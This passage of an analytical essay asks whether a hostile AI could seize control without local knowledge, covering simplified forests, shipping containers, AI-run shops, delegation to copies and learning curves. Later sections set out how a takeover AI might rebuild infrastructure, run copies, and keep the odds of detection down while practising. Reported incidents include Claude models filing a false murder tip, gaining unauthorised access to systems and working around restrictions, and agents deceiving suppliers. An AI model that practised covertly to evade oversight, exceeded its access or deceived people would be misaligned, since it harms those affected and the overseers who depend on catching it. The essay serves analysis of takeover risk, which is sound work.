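Alarm about later crops began in the 1920s, when second and third crops of spruce in Saxony grew poorly. According to FAO's *Evidence of productivity changes*, later investigations did not confirm an extensive problem. Evans, in *The sustainability of wood production in plantation forestry*, attributes much of the decline to planting spruce on unsuitable sites. This mistake was still a failure of local knowledge, but foresters could have avoided it by choosing more suitable sites, without bringing back the mixed forest.

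The FAO review also compares successive crops in other countries:

| Plantation | How later crops compared |
|---|---|
| Pine, South Australia | Second crop about 30% smaller, but later crops better than the first |
| Pine, most of one forest in Swaziland | Little change in the second crop, third crop 11% larger than the second |
| Chinese fir, southern China | Second crop about 10% smaller, third up to 40% smaller again |

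In South Australia, the losses ended when foresters stopped burning the debris after each harvest, stopped letting weeds spread, and planted better stock. Growers of Chinese fir removed or burned nearly everything that would have rotted into the soil. Growing a single species can therefore be sustainable, but growers have to know what the crop needs from the material they clear away.

European forests as a whole are growing faster than they used to. *Forest stand growth dynamics in Central Europe have accelerated since 1870* (Pretzsch, Biber and colleagues, 2014) found that spruce and beech stands were adding 10 to 30 per cent more timber a year than in 1960, and attributes the increase mainly to warmer weather and longer growing seasons. This is evidence against a general collapse, but it doesn't refute Plochmann, because a better climate could hide a loss of fertility.

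Historians also dispute how much the foresters destroyed. Scott contrasts the spruce with diverse old-growth forest, but Grewe points out that grazing and felling had already badly thinned many woods. According to *Farmer reviews Radkau, "Wood"* (Environment, Law, and History, 2013), the historian Joachim Radkau sees the "wood famine" that rulers complained of as more an institutional crisis than an ecological one. Villages had their own rules and courts for sharing wood, and the state pushed them aside. Grewe thinks real overuse and the rulers' wish for control both played a part in most places.

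Scott's warning that uniform forests are fragile has held up better than his account of the soil. Umweltbundesamt's *FW-I-6 + 7* (2023) reports that after the droughts of 2018 to 2020, the amount of timber damaged by spruce bark beetles rose to as much as 189 times its earlier average. Timber-Online's *The future of the German spruce* (2025) reports that Germany's stock of spruce fell by 17 per cent between 2012 and 2022. Timber-Online's *Summer of drought* (2018) reported that spruce was turning brown in mixed stands too. The losses therefore came from the choice of species as well as the uniform planting, though a mixed stand that loses its spruce still has other trees.

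Foresters planted much of this spruce after 1945 to replace timber felled for war reparations, according to DW. By then foresters had known about the risks for decades, and some had proposed a return to mixed woodland in the nineteenth century.

### Measures, surnames and containers

Other simplifications have lasted and caused much less regret. Ken Alder's *The Measure of All Things* (2002) cites a contemporary estimate that France had as many as 250,000 different units of weight and measure before the Revolution. A merchant in an unfamiliar town needed local help to know how much grain he was buying, until the metric system replaced the local units. In 1849 the Spanish governor of the Philippines ordered families without fixed surnames to take them from a printed catalogue, so officials could tell taxpayers apart without asking the neighbours.

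Scott concedes that some standardisation succeeded, including fixed measures and modern timber farms, according to a review by the blogger Scott Alexander that Grilo (2024) reposted as *Book Review*. Measures and surnames were safer to standardise than forests because they are only labels. Weighing grain in kilograms does not change the grain, but clearing the underbrush from forests changed the soil. Even so, France adopted the metric system in 1795 but did not make it permanently compulsory until 1840, because people kept using the old units.

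The shipping container succeeded even though it required physical changes. Dockers used to load sacks, barrels and crates one at a time, and had to know how to fit them together so that nothing shifted at sea. In 1956 the American haulier Malcom McLean sent 58 metal boxes from Newark to Houston on a converted tanker. Marc Levinson reports in *The Box* (2006) that loading loose cargo cost $5.83 a ton that year, while McLean's staff put the cost of loading his ship at less than 16 cents a ton.

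A crane driver can move a container without knowing what is in it. Somebody still has to pack it so that the goods don't shift, but that person works at the factory and knows the goods. Containers therefore moved much of the local knowledge from the port to the factory. They also required new cranes, ships and docks, and years of negotiation over container sizes and dockers' jobs. Old ports that couldn't adapt, including Manhattan's, lost most of their trade.

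### Why machines do well in spaces built for them

The philosopher Luciano Floridi calls this kind of change "enveloping" when people make it for machines. In robotics, an envelope is the space a robot can reach. *Children of the Fourth Revolution* (Floridi, 2011) gives the dishwasher as an example of a machine that comes with its own envelope. A dishwasher sprays hot water around a closed box, so it doesn't have to recognise each plate and judge how hard to scrub it, as a robot washing up at a sink would. A person still has to load the dishwasher and keep wooden spoons out.

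Amazon's warehouses work in much the same way. In 2012 the company bought Kiva Systems, whose robots carry whole shelves to workers who stand still. The robots navigate by reading codes on the floor, in an area people normally stay out of, so they don't need to understand what a warehouse looks like. In 2016 analysts at Deutsche Bank estimated that the robots cut a warehouse's operating costs by about 20 per cent, or $22 million a year. Picking a single item out of a crowded bin was much harder to simplify, and people kept doing it. In 2025 Amazon introduced a robot with a sense of touch that could handle about three-quarters of the items it stocked and called a person for the rest.

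The more capable a machine is, the less people have to change its surroundings. Waymo's driverless taxis rely on detailed maps that the company makes in advance, but they drive on ordinary streets among ordinary drivers. Floridi's view that driverless vehicles were improving because their surroundings had become easier for machines, rather than because machines had become intelligent, is now at most half true.

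The same may be true of paperwork. Older computer systems needed every fact entered in the right field, whereas a language model can read a rambling letter. In *High Modernism made our world* (Programmable Mutter), the political scientist Henry Farrell leaves open whether such models can capture some of the tacit knowledge that rules and categories miss. To the extent that they can, an AI would need to simplify a place less than Scott's officials did before ruling it.

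### Preparing websites, documents and roads for AI

Companies are changing software, online stores and websites so that AI systems can use them. In 2025 OpenAI and Google adopted the Model Context Protocol, a standard that Anthropic had published for connecting AI systems to databases and other software. In January 2026 Google and several large retailers announced a common standard that lets AI agents find products and pay for them. The next month Cloudflare, which handles traffic for millions of websites, began letting its customers give AI agents plain-text versions of their pages.

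Governments are adapting public data and roads for AI. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department published guidelines for making its public data easier for generative AI to use. In March 2025 Japan began reserving a lane for self-driving trucks at night on about 100 kilometres of the motorway between Tokyo and Nagoya, with roadside equipment to warn them of merging traffic. In 2024 China chose 20 cities to test roadside sensors that send what they detect to vehicles.

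None of these organisations is trying to help an AI take over. Shops want to sell to customers who buy through an agent, and Japan is short of truck drivers. Small businesses adapt too. Schneier on Security mentions restaurants that name themselves "Thai Food Near Me" to do better in mapping apps. Floridi dismissed the idea of an AI taking over the world as science fiction, but he warned that people might have to adjust to their machines because nothing else would work.

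People may already have done much of the simplifying that a hostile AI would need. An agent that can order from one shop through a common standard can order from thousands. But whoever builds such a standard also decides who may use it. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025, accusing it of sending a shopping agent into customers' accounts without Amazon's permission. A hostile AI would still have to get past such controls by stealing access or persuading someone to grant it.

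### Could a hostile AI rebuild what it needs?

To reduce the need for local knowledge further than people already have, an AI would have to rebuild things itself. Before a takeover, it would need money, permits and builders. A new warehouse for robots would attract little notice, since companies build them all the time, but clearing a town or fencing off a mining district would attract attention. The AI could avoid some of the difficulty by building on empty land, where it would have fewer old pipes and local disputes to learn about, though it would still need water, electricity and a road.

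Rebuilding also works only if the AI knows how to build the simple version. Intel was able to build new chip plants without fully understanding its existing ones. Its "Copy Exactly!" policy was to reproduce a working plant in every detail that might affect the process, because its engineers could not be sure which details mattered. Someone who copied Collins's laser this way would have reproduced the transformer without knowing that it was important. An AI could use the same method, but it would need thorough access to a working plant, and its copies would depend on the same suppliers as the original.

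Some of those suppliers are easy to overlook. The lasers that print many chips use neon, and before 2022 two Ukrainian companies purified about half of the neon that chip makers used, starting from a by-product of Russian steelmaking. An AI that closed steelworks it had no use for might have cut off its own supply of chips, much as the foresters cleared away dead wood that had been feeding the soil. When the war stopped both companies, chip makers had stocks and found other sources, so the mistake need not have been fatal. An AI with good purchasing records could also have traced the neon back to the steelworks, whereas the foresters could not have learned what dead wood did from any purchasing record.

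A simplified system also tends to fail all at once. Suppose that, for each design of cooling pump, there is a 1 per cent chance each year that a hidden flaw stops every pump of that design. An AI that used one design everywhere would have about a 26 per cent chance of losing all its cooling at least once in 30 years (1 − 0.99³⁰). If it divided its pumps equally among five designs with independent flaws, it would lose as many pumps on average, but the chance of losing them all in the same year would be only about three in a billion over the 30 years. But it would then have to learn about five kinds of pump, which would undo some of the simplification.

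An AI indifferent to people could accept losses that a government could not. The German states had to deal with peasants who kept stealing firewood and grazing their animals in the new forests, and with the lawsuits and protests that followed. An AI with enough robots could ignore the peasants' needs. It might also accept a loss of soil fertility that appeared only after 80 years, if it no longer needed the timber by then.

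The AI would still need its own supplies, though. Until it had another source of neon, it would have to keep the old steelworks running, and it would depend on the people who knew how to run them.

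## Can an AI delegate to local copies or to markets?

An AI that had to keep an old steelworks running could install a subagent there, meaning a copy or assistant that handles part of a task, and let it decide when to load the furnaces. This would follow Hayek's advice to leave decisions to whoever is on the spot, and the AI would still be in charge.

### What copying makes cheaper

Suppose a company and an AI each want to run a thousand depots, with somebody at each who can make decisions.

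| Step | Company of people | AI with copies |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Interviews strangers and sometimes chooses badly | Starts another copy, if it has the hardware |
| Training | Teaches each recruit separately | Teaches one copy and duplicates it |
| Trust | Needs contracts, supervision and bonuses | Starts with copies that have the same goals |
| Reporting | Gets short reports that may hide bad news | Can get complete logs |
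| Merging what was learned | Holds meetings, writes manuals, moves staff around | Shares notes or retrains on everyone's logs |

The largest advantage of delegating to copies may be that the AI can trust them. The operators in Roy's machine shop hid how fast they could work to protect their pay. A copy would have no pay to protect, so it would have no reason to hide its speed. But identical systems can still have conflicting goals. Copies share the original's goal if it is for the world to be a certain way, but if the original's goal is to keep *itself* running, each copy's goal is to keep itself running, and copies that are short of hardware become rivals.

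### What stays expensive

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig put the upper end at about a million tokens in 2025, or roughly 750,000 words. If 10,000 copies each sent the centre 500 words a day, it would receive five million words a day, nearly seven times what it could read at once. Other copies could condense the reports, but the centre would then work from summaries, as Hayek's planners worked from statistics.

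The copies could instead report only what is unusual. Chile tried this in the early 1970s with Project Cybersyn, which Fernández Salguero describes as combining near-real-time reports from industry with statistical detection of exceptions. Reporting only exceptions saves much reading, but it catches only problems that affect something the copies already measure.

Delay matters less, because a signal takes about a tenth of a second to reach the other side of the world through optical fibre, which is fast enough for ordering parts. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give financial trading and drone combat as cases where milliseconds matter and a local system should decide. During a takeover, opponents might cause much longer delays by cutting cables or jamming radio links. A copy that lost contact would have to act alone, on instructions that could not have covered every situation.

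Copies also stop being identical once they start work, because each has different experiences. They can share facts by writing notes, but a skill acquired through further training is stored in the billions of numbers that make up the model. Engineers can average the numbers of several copies, but this works badly when the copies have learned from very different data, as they would where local conditions differ widely. *Federated Learning with Non-IID Data* (Zhao et al., 2018) found that accuracy fell by up to 55 per cent when each copy had seen only one category of example. Later methods reduce this loss of accuracy, and an AI could instead retrain a single model on all the copies' logs.

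Subagents can also drift from their goal. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a small office business run by a version of Claude, with a second agent as its chief executive. Staff sometimes found that the two had spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence". Firmer instructions eventually stopped this. Drift would be harder to notice in a copy that had come to favour its own plant, since it might only ask for slightly more spare parts than it needed.

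### Large teams in mathematics and software

Agents in early AI teams often hindered one another. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), by Mert Cemri and colleagues, identified 14 kinds of failure in records of such teams at work. Roughly two-fifths of the failures came from how people had designed the team, for instance with unclear roles. About a third came from poor coordination, such as agents ignoring or withholding information, and the rest came from not checking the results adequately. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite the study as evidence that a single strong agent can often do better than a team.

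Much larger teams have since succeeded at some kinds of work. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), about 10,000 agents took 88 hours to find OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how dozens of agents, directed by the company's staff, produced a computer-checked version of a 15,000-page proof in 24 days. In software, hundreds of agents carried out the Hugging Face hack.

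These fields suit large teams unusually well. A proof checker accepts or rejects each step, so no agent has to trust another's work, and a failed attempt wastes only computing time. A theorem is also true everywhere, so all the agents can work from the same text. But even 10,000 agents could not tell which of a port's cranes was broken unless somebody checked. The success probably carries over to local work whose results instruments can measure quickly, such as cooling a data centre. It is much weaker evidence about work such as judging whether a supplier will keep a promise.

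### AI agents in charge of shops

Shops are a better test because a shopkeeper needs to know about one particular place. In early 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI systems, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Claude chose the stock, set prices and exchanged messages with customers, while people filled the shelves.

The agent lost money. Anthropic reports that the agent charged $3 for Coke Zero beside a staff fridge where the same drink was free, and continued after a customer pointed this out. An employee asked why it gave Anthropic staff a discount when they made up 99 per cent of its customers. It announced that it would end discount codes, then brought them back within days. In both cases, the agent failed to act on a relevant local fact that somebody had told it.

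Newer models and better tools largely ended the loss-making weeks, and the business expanded to New York and London. Anthropic found it especially useful to make the agent check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. A separate agent for branded clothing also helped, but the agent acting as chief executive did not. It approved about eight requests to treat customers leniently for every one it refused. Both this agent and the shopkeeper were ready to agree a fixed price for onions to be delivered in January, a kind of contract that American law has banned since 1958, until an employee stopped them. Anthropic thinks the two shared blind spots because they ran on the same model.

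Copies that make the same mistakes are poor checks on one another. Suppose each copy's estimate is equally accurate, and the errors of any two copies have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the error in the average of *n* estimates is then

ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*

times the variance for one copy. If ρ is 0.5, even a million copies are no more accurate together than two independent judges.

Andon Labs later opened larger businesses. A lead agent runs each one with subagents for purchasing, customer messages and deliveries, and hires people for the physical work, according to Fortune (2026). In April 2026 an agent called Mona, based on Google's Gemini, opened a café in Stockholm. It arranged the electricity and internet, advertised for staff and obtained a permit for outdoor seating.

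Mona also ordered 120 eggs although the café had no stove. When the baristas objected, it suggested using the high-speed oven, and they explained that the eggs would probably explode. Andon Labs also says that Mona's first permit application included its own sketch of a street it had never seen, and that the police sent the application back (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*). Some of the other mistakes were failures of memory. An Andon Labs employee explained that Mona forgot past orders once they were outside its context window (Landymore, 2026, *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*).

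By May the café had taken in about $5,700, and less than $5,000 remained of its budget of over $21,000, although the Associated Press notes that much of the money went on one-time setup costs. In November it still made fewer than ten sales on most days. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that on many days running the model cost at least as much as the café took in.

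A Claude-based agent called Luna has done no better with a shop in San Francisco. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) collects reports that its funds had fallen from $100,000 to $60,000 in about five months. Luna repeatedly mistook a built-in electrical cover in photographs of the shop for a loose coaster and asked the clerk to remove it. The clerk sometimes ignored Luna's instructions to check something in the back because he did not want to leave the sales floor unattended.

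### Simulated profits and real losses

Agents do far better in a simulation. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, each model starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine for a year. GPT-6 Astra finished with an average of $15,515. But in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, three of the newest models ran five real online businesses each, and all 15 lost money:

| Model | Total sales | Average loss per business |
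|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

The businesses in Faisal's *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (2026) ran for only 77 hours, and few new businesses make a profit that quickly. Astra lost the least money, partly because it spent only $65 per business on advertising. It also applied a 24-hour delivery rule so literally that it turned away paying customers. A similar 72-hour trial went worse. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven agents earned nothing between them, and one sent strangers invoices for over $12,000 for work it had not done.

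The gap between simulation and reality only weakly supports the critics' argument. It fits the argument because everything an agent needs to know in a simulation can reach it as text. But a simulated machine also comes with customers, whereas a real business has to find them, and many of the agents' failures came from bad memory or eagerness to please. The baristas knew there was no stove, and a more careful agent would have asked them before ordering the eggs.

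### Setting prices by trial and error

Even capable local copies would have to coordinate. *On the Economic Theory of Socialism* (1936–37), Lange's answer to Mises, describes a way to do this without collecting everything that managers know. A planning board announces a price for each material and machine. Every manager must use the cheapest method of production at those prices and expand output until the last unit costs as much to make as it sells for. The board raises the price of anything that runs short and lowers the price of anything left over.

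An AI could run the same procedure with its copies. Suppose that when copper is priced at *p* credits a ton, the copies that use it ask for 1,200 − 40*p* tons a day and the copies that mine it offer 20*p*. The centre knows neither formula. It starts at 10 credits and finds a shortage of 600 tons. If it adds one credit for every 100 tons of shortage, the price rises to 16 and the shortage falls to 240 tons. The next increase cuts the shortage to 96 tons. The price settles at 20 credits, where the mining copies supply the 400 tons a day that the others use.

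The centre must not react too strongly, though. If it changed the price by one credit for every 30 tons of shortage or surplus, the price would jump to 30, produce a surplus of 600 tons, drop back to 10, and keep swinging between the two.

Hayek replied in *Socialist Calculation: The Competitive "Solution"* (1940) that a board would change its prices too slowly. He added that many machines are built to order, so there is no standard product to price, and that the board could hardly check whether managers had found the cheapest method. An AI could revise millions of prices a second, and copies with its goals would try to find the cheapest method without supervision. But it would still be hard to use shortages to set the price of a machine that only one plant needs.

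### Markets among programs

In *Markets and Computation* (1988), the computer scientist Mark Miller and Eric Drexler, the advocate of self-copying factories, drew explicitly on Hayek to propose allocating computing resources through a market instead of a central board. They called this agoric computing, after the Greek word for a marketplace. Programs would own processor time and memory, and trade these and their own services. A program that others found useful would earn more and could afford more resources, so no central scheduler would have to judge its value.

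Recent experiments with trading agents have had mixed results. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Microsoft researchers simulated a market in which AI agents represented customers and businesses. The best models came close to the ideal outcome when suitable offers were easy to find, but did much worse as the market grew. All the models strongly favoured the first offer they received, so a fast reply counted 10 to 30 times as much as a better offer.

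Agents that each want to win may also cheat. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the three models did not collude, but all deceived suppliers. GPT-6 Sol, for instance, kept goods it had not paid for. An AI that gave each copy its own account and told it to maximise the balance would bring back the rival interests that copying was supposed to remove. It could instead have the copies bid honestly for the good of the whole, but it would then depend on every copy keeping to that goal.

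### A fact that no copy has

Internal prices can combine only what the copies already know. If a crane at a port has broken and no copy has noticed, no bid will reflect it.

A copy can still use prices to work out how much a missing piece of local information is worth. Suppose it has to send a shipment, and thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the crane at the port is broken. If it uses the port and the crane is broken, delays will cost it 10,000 credits. Another route avoids the risk but costs 3,000 credits more. Without more information, the copy should use the port, at an expected cost of 2,000 credits. If it could learn the crane's condition first, it would pay the extra 3,000 only when the crane was broken, an expected cost of 600. It should therefore pay up to 1,400 credits for an inspection, but the inspection needs a camera, a robot or a person at the port.

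An AI that trades in human markets gets some of this information without inspecting anything, because the price of copper reflects what miners and shippers know. It would lose this source of information if it replaced those markets with its own.

### How much control the AI would give up

Delegation is a good answer to the claim that an AI would fail because it could not plan everything centrally, but it does not supply the missing local facts. A copy running inside a steelworks knows no more about the furnace than a copy on another continent, unless it has sensors, machines that can act there, or workers who will tell it what they know. The AI can make another copy in minutes, but it would still need to equip or staff every site.

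The AI would also have to decide how much freedom to give the copies. If they need permission for every important decision, the central AI has to read their reports and understand their circumstances, which is the work it was trying to avoid. If they can act freely, people nearby can influence them. Anthropic's shop agents lost more than $1,000 in offices and newsrooms, partly because users manipulated them into giving away stock, according to OECD's *AI-Run Vending Machines Suffer Financial Losses and Manipulation in Real-World Trials* (2025). One employee persuaded the shopkeeper agent that a colleague had won an election to become its chief executive.

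A more capable AI would be harder to fool, but its copies would still share any remaining weaknesses. When one of Lugard's emirs changed sides, the others did not have to follow. Someone who found an argument that turned one copy against the centre could try it on all the rest.

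## How long does learning by doing take, and would it be noticed?

A copy of the AI in charge of a steelworks would probably run it badly at first, even with good sensors and willing staff, and improve as it saw the results. Economists call this learning by doing. Cotra argued that a general enough AI could learn an unfamiliar job this way, starting badly and getting better. But trial and error takes time, and people might notice the mistakes.

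### Twenty per cent off for every doubling

In 1936 the American aircraft engineer Theodore Wright published figures showing that the labour needed to build an aeroplane fell steadily as a factory built more of the same type. Each doubling of the total built so far cut it by about 20 per cent. Researchers have since found similar learning curves for many other products. The usual formula is

C = C₁*n*⁻ᵇ,

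where C₁ is the cost of the first unit, *n* is the number made so far and *b* measures how fast the cost falls. If each doubling leaves 80 per cent of the cost, then 2⁻ᵇ = 0.8 and *b* is about 0.32. To halve the cost, *n* has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*b*), or about 8.6. The next halving takes another factor of 8.6, so it needs far more practice than the one before:

| Cost compared with the first unit | Units made | Time at one unit a week |
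|---|---|---|
| Half | 9 | 2 months |
| A quarter | 74 | 17 months |
| An eighth | 639 | 12 years |

A hundred plants that each made one unit a week, and shared everything they learned, would reach the last row in about six weeks. So an AI could quickly learn tasks that are done often in many places, but could learn rare ones, such as restarting a national grid, only slowly.

In 1962 the economist Kenneth Arrow built a theory of economic growth on learning by doing. One of his examples was the Horndal ironworks in Sweden, where output per hour rose by about 2 per cent a year for 15 years with almost no new investment. Arrow thought that people learn by trying to solve problems, and soon learn little from repeating the same one. In his theory, as Levitt, List and Syverson summarise it, experience grows with investment because new machines keep creating new problems.

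### How much of it was experience?

The best-known case is the Liberty ship. American yards built about 2,700 of these cargo vessels between 1941 and 1945, all to much the same design. The first ships took around 230 days each, and the average later fell to about 42. Early studies credited most of the improvement to experience, partly because they lacked good figures for the yards' spending on equipment.

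Thompson (2001), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, found those figures in the National Archives. The yards kept adding equipment while they built the ships, and the estimated effect of experience shrank once he accounted for this. He also found evidence that the yards gained some of their speed by lowering quality. Some Liberty ships' hulls cracked, and a few ships broke in two, though brittle steel was also a cause. Across wartime military production, experience seems to explain only about half of the fall in costs. The other half came with time, regardless of how much a factory had made.

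In *Learning by New Experiences*, Mishina re-examined another wartime example, Boeing's B-17 bomber. He attributed the fall in labour per aircraft mainly to changes managers made to the production system as they kept raising the rate of output, rather than to workers repeating the same jobs. This fits Arrow's view that people learn from new problems.

If part of the apparent learning was really due to equipment, an AI would need money and builders as well as practice. Capital is the first of Ball's four obstacles, but equipment is still easier to buy than 15 years of experience.

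Where the learning ends up also matters. Levitt, List and Syverson found that defects per car at an assembly plant fell by roughly two-thirds in the first eight weeks of making new models. When a second shift started some weeks after the first, it made about as few mistakes as the first shift was making by then. Most of what the plant had learned was therefore in its equipment and procedures, and an AI that captured the plant would capture that knowledge too. Chip making may be different, since Lee's worry is about technicians who diagnose rare faults, a skill that a new shift could not pick up from the assembly line.

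### Factories that forget

Lockheed built 250 TriStar airliners between 1968 and the early 1980s. The labour needed for each one fell at first, as Wright's learning curve predicts, but rose again in the mid-1970s when orders declined and Lockheed cut production. The economist Lanier Benkard (2000) estimated that the company was losing about 39 per cent of its accumulated experience each year, so it had to keep building aircraft just to maintain its efficiency. If costs fall by 20 per cent each time experience doubles, a year without production at that rate of loss would raise them by about 17 per cent.

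Linda Argote and her colleagues had reported much faster forgetting in the Liberty shipyards, though Thompson later estimated a far slower rate from better data. Argote's team also found that yards that opened late started out more productive than the first yards had, but once a yard was running, it gained little from what the others were learning.

Copies of an AI should do better in both respects, since they don't retire and can share their logs. But an AI that relied on hired welders would lose their skill when they left, as Lockheed did.

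### Edison's filaments

In his essay for Understanding AI, Lee uses Thomas Edison to illustrate the need for practice. Edison tried 1,600 materials in his search for a light bulb filament, and said that genius was 1 per cent inspiration and 99 per cent perspiration. Lee thinks a superintelligence could supply the inspiration but would need a lot of human help with the perspiration, and that people won't want to help unless they understand what they are doing and why.

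Bostrom replies that a smarter designer would choose a design that needs little testing. This is persuasive about the choice of material, since a designer with modern chemistry would try tungsten first because it has the highest melting point of any metal. It is less persuasive about making the filament. Tungsten is brittle, and William Coolidge at General Electric spent several years learning how to draw it into a fine wire, succeeding only around 1910. Bostrom's comparison with Lego has the same weakness. Children can click the bricks together without measuring them because somebody learned how to make the company's moulds accurate to about a hundredth of a millimetre.

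Greater intelligence could still reduce the amount of practice needed, most simply by choosing trials better. If Edison could have ruled out 99 per cent of his materials in advance, he would have had 16 left to test. In some problems, one test can also cover many possibilities. Suppose a machine has 1,600 parts in a chain and one of them is faulty. An engineer who checks the signal halfway along learns which half contains the fault, and by continuing to halve the remaining parts will find it in at most 11 checks. If every part is equally suspect, even a brilliant engineer cannot guarantee to find it with fewer than 11 yes-or-no answers.

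Simulation can replace some trials. By Boeing's account, it tested 77 wings in wind tunnels when designing the 767 around 1980, but only 11 for the 787 about 25 years later, because computers had become good enough to predict the airflow. The 787 still reached its first customer more than three years late, after suppliers sent sections that were unfinished or did not fit together, and fasteners ran short. Boeing could simulate the air because the laws of fluid flow are the same everywhere, but it had no comparable model of its dozens of suppliers.

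A clever experimenter can also learn more from each trial. In 2025 Milad Abolhassani's group at North Carolina State University described an automated chemistry laboratory that varied the mixture continuously and measured it every half-second, rather than only after each reaction had finished. This gave at least ten times as much data as the older method.

The remaining way, which Ball emphasises, is to run trials side by side. He thinks AI will produce many more good predictions, but that these are of little use until somebody checks them. He has therefore long argued for automated laboratories that run thousands of experiments in parallel, and he has written the idea into public policy. This is in tension with his case against takeover, because the more such laboratories people build, the less the need for experiments would delay an AI with access to them.

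Running trials in parallel saves less time when each trial is slow or depends on the one before. Edison's later bamboo filaments lasted up to 1,200 hours, and testing whether a bulb lasts that long takes 50 days, even if a thousand bulbs are tested at once. A wafer of advanced chips takes around three months to pass through a plant. Engineers can try many changes on different wafers in the same batch, but if each set of changes depends on the final results of the previous one, they get only about four rounds a year.

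### Practice by machines

In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had designed experiments for Ginkgo's automated laboratory to find a cheaper way of making protein without living cells. The laboratory tested more than 36,000 mixtures in six rounds, running tests in parallel, and GPT-5 used the results of each round to plan the next. The cost of the protein fell by 40 per cent compared with the best earlier method. The same tests would have taken about four years if run one at a time, at an hour each.

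This is good evidence that an AI can learn from physical trials and not only from text. But the experiment involved a single protein, the results were easy to measure, and people still prepared and loaded the materials. The six rounds also needed a laboratory that Ginkgo had spent years building.

Robots can improve quickly at narrow tasks. In 2025 a Berkeley team that included the roboticist Sergey Levine reported that robot arms had learned to do jobs such as fitting a memory module into a computer almost perfectly after one to two and a half hours of practice, with people correcting them along the way. Physical Intelligence's robots also needed practice to make espresso reliably. In both cases the robot could try again within seconds and somebody could tell at once whether it had succeeded, so these results are weak evidence of how quickly a robot could learn a repair that comes up once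 a year.

### A one per cent chance of being noticed

Even if an AI had time to learn by doing, people might notice it practising. Suppose it has to practise something it has no permission to do, and each trial independently has a 1 per cent chance of being noticed. The chance that at least one trial is noticed reaches 63 per cent after 100 trials and 95 per cent after 300.

Running all 300 trials at once would save time, but the chance of being noticed would still be 95 per cent. It might even be higher, since 300 unusual events in a day attract more attention than 300 spread over a year. An AI that chose its trials better and could learn the same thing from 30 would have only a 26 per cent chance of being noticed. So Bostrom's smarter designer would save time and reduce the risk, while Ball's parallel laboratories would only save time.

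The risk of being noticed is greater for anyone who needs to become good at a task, because each further improvement takes many more attempts. On Wright's figures, someone who has made ten attempts needs 86 in total to halve the cost or error, and about 740 to halve it again. The chance that someone has noticed is 58 per cent by the 86th attempt and over 99.9 per cent by the 740th.

The 1 per cent figure is only an illustration, and the assumption that trials are independent matters at least as much. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that nobody is checking, and otherwise each trial has a 2 per cent chance of being noticed. The average risk per trial is still 1 per cent, but the chance that somebody notices at least one of 300 trials falls from 95 per cent to about 50. Critics who rely on a large number of trials to expose an AI therefore assume that somebody is looking. Assuming independence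 can also understate the risk of detection, because people who have found one strange event tend to search for more.

### A false tip in Philadelphia

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) provides some evidence on how quickly people notice. The report describes Claude models that submitted sensitive forms on real websites when they should not have, ran commands on a server through a basic software flaw, and worked around restrictions to reach data. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies.

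In one case, Anthropic had told Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page was a Philadelphia police site that collects tips about unsolved murders. On 18 July, the model submitted a tip there, writing that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description. According to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), Anthropic found the submission in its own logs on 28 September, 72 days later. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October. Their website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it.

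Claude models also filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a State Department form, and officials processed none of them, according to *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (Stan, 2026). Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for its internal tests.

An earlier and more serious incident took longer to find. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup mistake had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed the fourth, from January, which the company came across only in August while gathering transcripts for METR.

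So even a company that keeps full records of its models, and has strong reason to read them, can take two to seven months to notice an incident. These delays come from tests in which the models weren't trying to learn how to take over and the harm was small, which is partly why nobody outside noticed. A series of botched trials in a chip plant would ruin wafers, and engineers would quickly investigate. But we can't tell from these cases how often people miss such actions entirely, because reports only include incidents that someone found.

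The records did allow late discovery. After finding the January incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, Claude reviewed those, and the search found no other incidents as severe. People could never have read that many, so AI also makes it easier to notice what AI systems have done. Late discovery is still useful if an AI needs years of practice, but of little use if it needs only weeks, because premise 5 of the critics' argument requires people to act before the attempt succeeds.

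### Practising in the open

Most of the practice an AI would need is ordinary work. A system that a company uses to schedule furnaces or adjust chip-making machines can make thousands of attempts openly, and the company will be pleased when the results improve. The 1 per cent risk doesn't apply, because the system is doing nothing improper. DeepMind's cooling system improved this way over nine months, while Google measured its progress.

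The time needed to learn by doing is therefore a serious obstacle mainly for an AI that starts outside the companies that do the work, or acts before they have given it the relevant jobs. If companies already employed the AI, they would know it had become good at the work, but they could not tell from this what else it might do with the skill.

An AI can learn how a power station behaves by running one, but it can't practise some things, such as a coup, through legitimate work. For those, it would be relying on a first attempt, and its opponents would learn from that attempt too.
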